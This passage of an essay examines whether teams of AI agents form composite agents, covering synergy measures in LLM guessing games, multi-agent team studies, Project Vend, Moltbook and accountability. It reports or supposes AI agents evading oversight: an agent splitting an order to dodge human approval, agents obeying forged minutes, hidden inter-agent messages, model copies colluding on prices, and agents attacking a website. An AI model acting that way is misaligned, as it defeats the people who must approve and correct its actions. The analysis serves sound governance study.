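On the group-error test, only about 3.5 per cent of the GPT-4.1 groups beat their shuffled records at the usual 5 per cent threshold, fewer than expected by chance alone. The evidence for synergy on this test therefore comes from pooling the groups, which gave highly significant results under every prompt.

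The pair test detected synergy in more groups, with 37 per cent showing it under the plain prompt, 44 per cent with personas, and 18 per cent when agents also thought about the others. But the ranking depended on the analysis. Riedl repeated the test after sorting guesses into three levels instead of two. When he removed steady trends over time, only groups with the first two prompts showed synergy. When he removed what the mechanical players would have done, only groups that thought about the others showed it. Riedl considers the comparison with mechanical players stricter and attributes the result from removing trends to sparse data.

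The difference was clearer in groups of three. With the plain prompt or personas alone, the three agents' guesses revealed almost nothing about the group's next error. When agents were prompted to think about the others, their guesses revealed a significant amount. But all three agents' guesses revealed no more than those of the most informative pair, so the improvement came from agents aligning with the group's needs, not from a more complicated pattern among three. Agents prompted to think about the others also differed more consistently from one another than agents given the other prompts.

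This prompt didn't significantly change how often groups won. Across all the groups, neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups that had both early in the game did better. Riedl interprets this to mean that a group needs members who do different things and also work toward the same goal. Which personas a group contained and how varied they were didn't seem to matter.

Riedl then ran 100 groups per prompt with each of four other models. The last two columns show whether the pooled tests found synergy.

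| Model | Won with plain prompt | Won with personas | Won when also thinking about others | Pair test | Group-error test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 11% | 14% | 5.5% | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | 53% | 59% | 61% | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | 60% | 75% | 71% | Yes | No |
| Qwen3 235B (Alibaba) | 51% | 71% | 58% | Yes | Yes |

The smallest model passed the pair test even though its groups nearly always lost, mostly because they swung between too high and too low. A group can therefore have synergy that doesn't help it reach its goal. Gemini's result on the group-error test is mixed, since its typical score was above zero with two of the three prompts.

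Unlike the other models, Qwen3 got stuck when its agents were told that 8 was too low and 9 was too high. They reread the instructions repeatedly, looking for a whole number in between. Some recognised that the other agents' guesses might have changed, but still couldn't settle on an answer. Riedl had to add an instruction to repeat the last guess after more than one reconsideration, so Qwen3's prompt differed slightly from the other models'.

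All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and much more capable ones have replaced them, so the success rates are weak evidence of how current agents would play. The method doesn't depend on the model, but Riedl tried it on only one game, which he chose because winning requires complementary behaviour. He also didn't try to show that groups do better than a single agent, which could find a hidden number by repeatedly halving the range.

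### Passing one test and failing the other

Jørgensen and colleagues test whether a model with one agent predicts what a group will do after an intervention, while Riedl tests whether the members carry information jointly. A group can pass one test and fail the other.

Suppose the firm opens two shops with similar customers, and the manager sets the same price for bread in both. The price is high half the time and low half the time, and in nine weeks out of ten it is the same as the week before. When customers become poorer or a rival opens, the manager switches to the pricing policy that now earns the most. An observer who treats the two shops as one agent predicts all of this correctly.

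Yet the shops have no synergy. They are so well coordinated that either shop's price this week gives as much information about next week's prices as both together, about 0.53 bits. The group-error test, with the shops' total price in place of the error, subtracts this information twice, once for each shop, so the shops fail with a score of 0.53 − (0.53 + 0.53) = −0.53.

Conversely, two lamps on a shop sign can have synergy without forming a non-trivial agent. Every minute, the left lamp lights if exactly one of the two was on the minute before, and the right lamp lights or stays dark at random. Neither lamp's state alone gives any information about what the pair will do next, but both together give one bit, so the lamps have synergy on the pair test. Their wiring never changes in response to anything else, so Jørgensen and colleagues' theorem rules out their forming a non-trivial agent. Riedl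 likewise warns against reading synergy as a sign of sophisticated thought, since it also arises in simple processes such as the spread of a contagion.

Synergy, like a Markov blanket, is thus a statistical pattern that many non-agents have. The test with interventions is better suited to deciding whether a group is one agent, because it tests for goals and for what the group would do if its circumstances changed. It is also harder to run, since the analyst has to change those circumstances or have a trustworthy model of what would happen. Riedl changed the agents' prompts but kept the target fixed during each game. A test for agency could change the target halfway through a game and check whether the group's total responds as a single player's guess would.

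Measuring synergy is more useful for finding out how a group holds together. An observer who can see only one of the staircase switches can't tell anything about the lamp, but the price is still available if one of the two shops loses its price list.

### The case for information decomposition and the disputes over it

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) argues for wider use of these measures. When AI researchers claim that a system is more than the sum of its parts, some mean that a team scored higher than its best member, and others mean that no single component of a network explains a behaviour. Such claims are often hard to compare or refute. Riedl and Rosas propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about the outcome of a task, a condition researchers can test.

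They think the same measures can apply at very different scales. One of their examples is a study by Pedro Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, who treated the attention heads of language models as the parts. Attention heads are components that bring together information from different places in a text. Heads in the middle layers worked synergistically, while those in the early and late layers were mostly redundant. Disabling the synergistic heads did disproportionate damage on complex tasks. Untrained networks had no such core, so the models must have acquired it in training.

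Riedl and Rosas see causal abstraction and decomposition as complementary, with the first identifying the right large-scale variables and the second then describing what kind of information the parts carry about them. However, their criterion is meant for emergence, and a group can be one agent without meeting it, as the example of the firm's two shops shows.

The main technical dispute is over how to measure redundancy. Suppose the firm's strongbox opens only if the miller and the baker both turn their keys, and each independently does so on half of all days. Knowing what both did gives about 0.81 bits of information about whether the box opened, and knowing what either one alone did gives about 0.31. These figures give only three equations for the four unknown amounts in the decomposition, so calculating those amounts requires an additional rule.

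| Rule for redundancy | Redundant | Unique to each key | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The smaller of the two individual amounts | 0.31 | 0 | 0.50 |
| None, because the keys turn independently | 0 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Riedl and Rosas mostly use the first rule, known as *minimum mutual information*. They acknowledge that it can indicate redundancy between unrelated sources, as it does here. Researchers have proposed many alternatives, but some of the properties they want in a measure are incompatible. Riedl and Rosas conclude that no measure is best for every purpose and that researchers should choose one to suit their data.

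The choice affects how to interpret the guessing game. Riedl used the minimum rule as an additional check and described it as conservative about synergy because it tends to overestimate redundancy. But with two sources, overestimating redundancy also raises the estimate of synergy, as the strongbox shows. Subtracting the score of shuffled records may remove some of this inflation, but the rule isn't conservative by itself.

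The dispute does not affect synergy minus redundancy, which always equals what both sources reveal together minus the sum of what each reveals alone. For the strongbox, this is 0.19 bits under either rule. A positive difference proves that there is some synergy. A measure called O-information extends this comparison to larger groups, so critics may reasonably ask why anyone needs the full decomposition. Riedl and Rosas reply that a net figure hides too much, since a group with a lot of both synergy and redundancy can have the same balance as a group with neither. In the guessing game, success was associated with having both.

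Larger groups also make the full decomposition impractical. Two sources give four amounts to calculate, three give 18, and five give 7,579. The calculation is intractable for six or more, so Riedl examined the groups of ten mostly through pairs and threes. Whether a group hits its target depends on all ten guesses at once, so these tests could miss some of the coordination that wins the game. The group-error test can detect synergy among any number of agents, but as with the two shops, it counts repeated information against the group.

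## Organisations of people and AI systems

The agents in Riedl's guessing game couldn't talk to one another, and nobody directed them. AI teams that do real work usually exchange messages, share files and answer to people who can stop them. The four conditions for a composite agent apply to such a team much as they do to a firm, except that an engineer can change any of these conditions in an afternoon by editing the team's software.

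### How an AI team is built

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides a single AI agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model is a large language model that plans the next step. The harness is software that turns the plan into an action, such as sending an email, and returns the result to the model so it can plan again. The scaffold adds tools and sometimes a memory.

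A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context*. On a long job, old drafts and search results fill the context. A team of agents works around this limit by dividing the work. A lead agent takes on the whole job and starts workers, each with its own context, that report back only what they found.

Anthropic described such a team in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). The lead agent saves its plan outside its context before it starts, because it could otherwise lose the plan halfway through. It then starts several workers that search in parallel. Early versions sometimes started 50 workers to answer a simple question, so the engineers added rules about how much effort to spend on each kind of question.

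In a team like this, the harness sets most of the boundary by determining which files the agents can read and which accounts they can use. The saved plan and common files are the shared memory. Control is split between the lead agent, which assigns the work, and the people who set the goal. Reid and colleagues note that a harness can also include approval checkpoints, where an agent must wait for permission. The common aim is whatever the people asked for, if the lead agent passes it on accurately.

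A team can also work without a lead agent. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described how 16 copies of Claude had written a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Each agent claimed a task by putting a file in a shared folder, and the others left that task alone. This worked well while there were many separate faults to fix. But when the agents tried to compile the core of the Linux operating system, they all hit the same fault, repaired it and overwrote one another's repairs. They made progress again after Carlini had an existing compiler handle most of the files, so that different agents met different faults.

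### A purchasing office with two people and four agents

Suppose the miller and the baker's firm now has twenty shops and a purchasing office. Cat and Dan work there with four AI agents. The lead agent collects the shops' requests, one worker agent looks for suppliers, another compares their offers, and a third places orders. They all use one purchasing file, and Cat must approve any order above 500 coins.

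| Condition | What supplies it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The accounts through which the office receives requests and spends money | A shop manager's private assistant also orders flour |
| Shared memory | The file of orders, promises and complaints | A new worker starts without reading the file |
| Control structure | The lead agent's assignments and Cat's approval | Cat approves orders without reading them |
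| Common aims | A budget, and a rule that no shop may run out of flour | The worker comparing offers considers only the price |

If none of these failures is common, the office is a composite agent nested in the firm. An observer can predict that a shop low on flour on Monday will have an order in by Tuesday, without knowing whether Cat, Dan or a program noticed the shortage.

The replacement test is harder to pass with AI members than with people. Suppose a mill once sent damp wheat and Dan recorded it. Cat and Dan have since changed jobs, and the firm has switched to a different model. The switch replaced all four agents on the same day, so no experienced colleague was left to tell the new ones about the mill. The office will ask for a sample before buying there again only if the warning is in the file and the new agents look for it.

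Control is easier to lose gradually. If 40 orders a day need approval and each takes five minutes to check, Cat spends a little over three hours on them. With 400 orders, she would have barely a minute for each, even if she spent all day on them. The agents would still wait for her approval, but the lead agent would in effect decide nearly every purchase. An agent could also avoid her entirely by splitting an order for 900 coins into two for 450. It might do this just because small orders arrive sooner, with no intention of escaping supervision.

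Buying more AI doesn't by itself create such an office. Mollick (2026) observes in *The Organizational AI Gap* that a company where 10,000 people each have a powerful AI has only 10,000 private accounts, which give the organisation no advantage. If Cat and Dan each used a private assistant that couldn't see the other's orders, each might buy all the flour needed for Easter.

### When a team beats a single agent

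In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Yubin Kim and colleagues measured how much these arrangements matter. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Members of an *independent* team work separately, and the system combines their answers. A *centralised* team has a lead agent, while members of a *decentralised* team discuss the task as equals. A *hybrid* team has a lead agent but also lets the workers talk to each other. Every arrangement had the same tools and a similar computing budget, so a team couldn't do better just by using more computing power.

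| Task | Single agent's score | Change with a lead agent | Change with equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing companies' finances | 35% | +81% | +75% |
| Searching the web for obscure facts | 32% | +0.2% | +9% |
| Routine office work | 63% | −1% | +6% |
| Planning how to craft objects in a game | 57% | −50% | −41% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score, so a lead agent raised the score for financial analysis from 35 to about 63 per cent. That work divides easily, because one agent can study a company's sales while another studies its debts. In the crafting game, each step uses up materials that a later step may need, so agents planning separate steps interfere with each other. Every kind of team did worse there than the single agent, and the independent team scored 70 per cent lower.

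Structure also affected how far mistakes spread. By the study's measure, independent teams multiplied errors 17.2 times compared with a single agent, and centralised teams 4.4 times. A simple example shows why checking may help. If five workers each have a 5 per cent chance of making a mistake that spoils the result, at least one will do so 23 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). If a lead agent catches three-quarters of the mistakes, the chance of a spoiled result falls to 6 per cent.

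Kim and colleagues found that teams brought little or no benefit once a single agent could solve about 45 per cent of the tasks. Four of their five main patterns held when they later tried GPT-5.2, a newer OpenAI model. Better models might therefore make teams unnecessary, but people also give better models harder work, on which a single agent may again score below 45 per cent.

Anthropic reported a larger advantage for its research team, which beat a single agent by 90 per cent on the company's own test. But Anthropic says such teams use about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat, while a single agent uses about four times as much. On a separate test of web search, the amount of text alone explained about 80 per cent of the differences in performance. Much of the team's advantage may therefore come from doing more work, an explanation that Kim and colleagues tried to rule out by using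 equal budgets.

Teams can also fail to use what their best member knows. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Aneesh Pappu and colleagues (2026) let teams of AI agents organise their own discussions. The teams did up to 38 per cent worse than their most expert member, even when they were told who the expert was. Members tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's, and did so more in larger teams. Members of human groups with a good transactive memory know whom to ask, but these agents didn't defer to the expert even when they knew who it was. Compromising did make the teams harder for a hostile member to mislead.

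Current models are much stronger than the ones in these studies, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a team would achieve now. The effect of dividing a task is more likely to hold for newer models, because it depends on whether one part of the work needs the results of another.

### A search by 950 agents

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, which bacteria use against viruses and biologists use to edit genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new enzyme system did. A database search is easy to divide among agents because each can examine different sequences without waiting for the others.

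The announcement led to a dispute about credit, which CNN reported in *Anthropic's "Claude-led" CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

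One condition at issue here is the composite agent's boundary. If the Copenhagen team's conversations had reached the 950 agents, the search would have had an input that its description left out. According to The New York Times in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic denied this, saying that it didn't train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team couldn't read them.

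The other factor is control. If biologists only asked for unusual enzymes and then waited, the agents made most of the choices that led to the discovery. If the biologists also suggested which families of genes to examine and dropped unpromising leads, the discoverer was a composite of people and agents. Unlike the number of agents, a full record of who proposed each change of direction would help to distinguish these cases, especially if someone could rerun the search without the human suggestions.

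### The shop in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's Project Vend shows control in more detail, because the company published many of the project's failures. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let a Claude agent nicknamed Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius chose the stock, set prices and answered customers, while people filled the shelves.

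The shop lost money. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than they cost and gave a discount to Anthropic's employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When someone pointed this out, it announced an end to discounts, but within days it was offering them again. Although the shop had records and a stated aim, its decisions had little effect on what it did a few days later.

In the second phase, described in December 2025, Anthropic used newer models, gave Claudius better tools for tracking stock and customers, and added other agents. One designed merchandise. Another, called Seymour Cash, was the chief executive and was supposed to keep Claudius to its targets. The business improved, and loss-making weeks became rare. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the shop gave more refunds and store credit instead. Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it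 refused them.

Anthropic gave more credit to procedures than to the added supervisor. One procedure made Claudius look up costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. Such a rule works like an entry in Weber's files because it applies regardless of what the agent prefers. Claudius and its supervisor, Cash, both ran on Claude, so Cash probably shared many of the weaknesses it was there to correct.

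Neither agent could reliably tell who had authority over it. During a vote on what to name the chief executive, an employee convinced Claudius that a member of staff had been elected to the job. When The Wall Street Journal tried a version of the shop in its newsroom in late 2025, journalists persuaded Claudius to give its stock away. After Cash intervened, a journalist produced forged board minutes suspending Cash's powers, and the agents accepted them. The shop ended more than 1,000 dollars in debt. A bakery's helper might also believe a forged note, but would probably ask the baker about it in person.

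### Agents that trade or post

The agents in the shop shared one stock of goods and one account, but many AI agents meet only as buyers and sellers. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which 100 agents shopped for customers and 300 sold for businesses. The buyers strongly tended to accept the first offer they received, which rewarded fast sellers over good ones. An observer could predict this pattern across the whole market, but each agent worked for its own customer or business, as the miller and the baker did before their merger.

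Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, led to bolder claims. Most of its members ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets an agent operate continuously on someone's computer. They posted, commented and soon created a mock religion called Crustafarianism. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) call such platforms "embryonic glimpses" of collective agency among billions of human and artificial minds.

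Berdinsky and Ushakov (2026), in *Beyond Feedforward Networks*, claim that agents on Moltbook had already begun to fuse into a collective subject. They propose a measure,

*S* = log(max(*ρ*, 1)) × *C*,

where *C* counts the loops in a system and *ρ* is roughly how much a signal grows as it goes round. A group has fused, in the strong sense, if its *S* is greater than the sum of its members' scores.

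They offer two episodes as evidence: the mock religion, and a group of agents that switched to writing in ROT13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one thirteen places later in the alphabet. They infer that *S* had crossed the threshold, but they do not calculate *S* for Moltbook. Both episodes can be explained without a fused group. People invent religions together without becoming one agent, and ROT13 is a familiar internet joke that language models know from their training and a moderator can easily decode.

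The threshold is too low. Berdinsky and Ushakov give each single Moltbook agent a score of zero, so the group passes if its *S* is above zero, which takes only one loop that amplifies a signal. A microphone, an amplifier and a loudspeaker form such a loop when the microphone is so close to the loudspeaker that the system howls. If the signal doubles on each trip round the loop, *ρ* = 2, *C* = 1 and *S* = 0.69, while each part alone scores zero. By this rule, the three together would be a collective subject. Berdinsky and Ushakov's computer-checked proof establishes that the formula gives a positive number for any such loop, but it doesn't connect that number with goals.

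Other research makes fusion on Moltbook look unlikely. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people were behind the site's 1.5 million registered agents, and that people could post as if they were agents. Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) treats irregular posting as a sign that a person is prompting an agent, because OpenClaw agents normally wake on a regular schedule. None of the famous episodes Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents on the site hardly changed in response to one another, and that the site developed no lasting leaders or shared social memory.

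Better evidence of fusion would require logs that separate people's posts from agents' posts, and some sign that the group kept pursuing an aim when circumstances changed. For example, the site's owners might delete the forum where the religion began. The claim of fusion would deserve more attention if agents then regrouped elsewhere, assigned one another the work of restoring the lost texts, and kept at it without prompting from the agents' owners.

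### Whether the agent is the model or the organisation

People use "an AI" to mean a set of model weights, one running copy, or a character such as Claude that several models share. In *Human organisations as an intuition pump for AI's unit of agency*, Variengien (2026) argues that none of these is a good unit for questions about power, values or deals. He proposes looking instead at groups of AI instances that act together, which he compares to human organisations. In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle also dispute the common assumption in AI research that agency belongs only to individuals.

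The example of the purchasing office supports Variengien's view. If a rival bakery's office uses the same model, the two offices run on identical weights but bargain against each other over the same wheat. A seller has to know which office is buying. If the firm switches models, its supplier still expects payment for last week's order.

But the weights still matter, because a flaw in the model would appear in both offices at once, unlike a flaw in a human employee. Variengien also thinks it matters which notion of self AIs adopt. Simon's employees came to identify with their firm, but an AI agent might identify with other copies of its model. The agents in the two offices could then agree on a price that suited neither bakery, and we would predict their behaviour best by treating the copies as one agent.

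*a phylogeny of agents* describes a hypothetical, fully automated AI firm that looks *aligned* (it does what people want from it) under some descriptions and badly misaligned under others. An economist sees a firm that obeys the law and earns money for its shareholders, and a decision theorist sees one that pursues its stated goal exactly. But a researcher who studies cooperation sees it driving its competitors into a race that harms everyone, and a biologist sees a system so specialised that one shock could destroy it.

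These verdicts are compatible because each is based on a different standard, just as a human firm can be legal, profitable and fragile at once. Differences between descriptions are more troubling when they extend to what counts as the agent. Every agent in the purchasing office may meet its own target while the office as a whole overspends, so an auditor who tests the agents one at a time would miss the overspending.

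### Societies of agents

If organisations are the right unit, the most capable AI may also be an organisation. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest that artificial general intelligence may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. Evans and colleagues support this by arguing that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new social units, such as those that language and writing made possible. For example, a Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy.

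They also report that single reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, produce internal debates between different points of view, though nobody trained them to, and that strengthening this conversational style made them more accurate. The result suggests that argument helps reasoning, but it doesn't show that the voices are agents, since a novelist can also work out a plot by writing a quarrel between two characters.

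A group can outperform its members without becoming an agent. In *Q&A*, an interview with Franklin and Rachman (2026), Christian List describes a study in which Nicholas Miller marked the exam of an imaginary student who gave the class's most common answer to each multiple-choice question. This student did much better than the real students on average. The class had no common goal and took no action together, so by List's definition it wasn't an agent.

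Kim and colleagues' results also limit the case for societies, since one agent beat every team at planning in the crafting game. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) are more cautious than Bratton and colleagues. In *From AGI to ASI*, they treat large collectives as one of four routes to superintelligence, alongside larger models, new kinds of AI and self-improving systems, and say that several of these may happen at once.

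People may not have to design organisations of people and AI systems themselves. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) writes that he had expected that people would have to design teams of agents carefully and that working out how would take time. He changed his mind after OpenAI used thousands of agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents exchanged about 2.7 million messages in 88 hours, or more than 500 a minute, too many for a human manager to read as they arrived.

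By Mollick's own account, OpenAI set the goals, divided the agents into groups and later moved them from other problems to Navier–Stokes. Its Codex software passed the best ideas between groups, and the agents decided what to tell one another within each group. The swarm organised its work but didn't choose its purpose, a division that Weber would have recognised in a ministry. We can't tell from one success whether a structure designed by people would have been faster. The teams that Pappu and colleagues studied also organised themselves, and they did worse than their best members.

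### Goals that no member has

If agents can arrange their own teams, they might also form a composite agent that nobody planned. In the earlier example of the bakery's window display, the actor and the critic together sought something that neither sought alone. Reid and colleagues list several ways an unplanned composite agent could escape supervision, including hidden messages between agents and abilities that a population has but no single agent does.

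Suppose the purchasing office's workers each follow a sensible rule. One looks for suppliers like those the office has used before, another prefers quick replies, and the lead agent gives most work to whoever finishes soonest. After a year, the office buys everything from one large mill. When Cat adds two small mills to the list, the office stops using them within a month. The office seems to want to depend on a single supplier, even though nobody in it wants that.

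A sceptic would say that this pattern is an accident, explained by the small mills' slow replies and the agents' rules. That explanation and the alternative, that the office aims to use a single supplier, make different predictions if the small mills start replying faster than the large one. If the office then spread its orders among them, it was only favouring speed. If it found a new reason to return to a single supplier each time Cat removed the old one, treating it as an agent with that aim would start to be justified.

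Repairing a problem in an organisation depends on whether it is an accident or the result of a composite agent pursuing its own aim. Changing one rule should fix an accident for good, but a composite agent might reach the same result by another route. Similar behaviour among AI systems is weak evidence of a composite agent, because copies of one model tend to make the same choices even when they never communicate.

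Mollick briefly describes a real case of unplanned cooperation, which he calls the Hugging Face Incident. AIs formed teams, communicated in unintended ways and attacked a website. This is good evidence that control can arise among agents without a designer. It is weaker evidence of a new goal, because each agent may have been trying to get into the site before they teamed up. To show that the goal belonged only to the group, an investigator would have to run the agents separately and find that none of them pursued it.

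### Who answers for an AI team

Suppose the purchasing office orders 6,000 sacks of flour instead of 60. The worker that misread the request no longer exists, the lead agent passed the number on, and Cat approved it among 400 other orders. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that the law must first identify which AI caused a harm, and that AIs can copy themselves, split and merge. Even a "single" agent is often several copies running on different models.

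For the mill that delivered the flour, the answer can be simple. The firm ordered it, so the firm pays or negotiates. A tribunal in British Columbia reached a similar conclusion in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), after the chatbot on Air Canada's website gave a passenger wrong information about fares. It rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. Since January 2026, a California law has also barred companies that develop or use an AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

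This settles who pays the mill, but not who in the firm should have prevented the mistake. Bratton and colleagues argue that performance doesn't depend on whether a person, an AI or a group fills a role. In his comment *Agent networks*, the governance adviser Neely (2026) accepts this for the quality of the work but not for accountability. He wants a named person to be responsible for the whole system, including how its parts are connected. In the purchasing office, that person would need the power to reduce the number of orders, since blaming Cat for missing one error in 400 would change little.

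Software can prevent some mistakes that the law can only punish. Desai (2026) argues that modern software engineering addresses several worries about AI agents in ways that may be stronger than the legal discipline of human agents. He emphasises client-server systems, in which a central computer handles requests from other programs. The firm's server could refuse any order too large for the storeroom, whatever the agents had decided. The firm might dismiss a human buyer who ignored the same limit, but the flour would already have arrived.

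Such controls work best when one organisation runs every agent. Reid and colleagues distinguish this from shared environments, where several organisations accept common rules, and from open ones such as the public internet, where no central authority exists. The firm can switch off its own agents. If it joins an online grain market, it can't inspect a supplier's agents and has to rely on the market's rules. On the open internet, it may not even know whose agent it is dealing with. Evans and colleagues propose that governments use their own AI systems as auditors, for example to check a company's hiring software for discrimination, but someone would still have to be accountable for those systems.

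List is concerned about *responsibility gaps*, in which a system causes harm that nobody can trace to a particular person's act or omission. Companies offer a partial model for dealing with these gaps, because a court can hold a company liable even when no employee is. Pettit stresses that a company's human members can also refuse to take part. *What Kind of Thing is Artificial Intelligence?* is bleaker and treats people as only the vessels through which a corporation acts. Replacing staff with copies of one model may bring companies closer to that description. An AI agent can refuse an order, but if one copy doesn't object to it, the others probably won't either.

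The model also relies on companies having something to lose. List notes that a court can take a corporation's assets and asks what the equivalent would be for an AI system. In the same interview, Franklin mentions that Argentina's government is considering legal status for corporations run by AI. People harmed by such a company could sue it in its own name, but they would recover little unless the law also required it to hold money or insurance, or made its owners pay.
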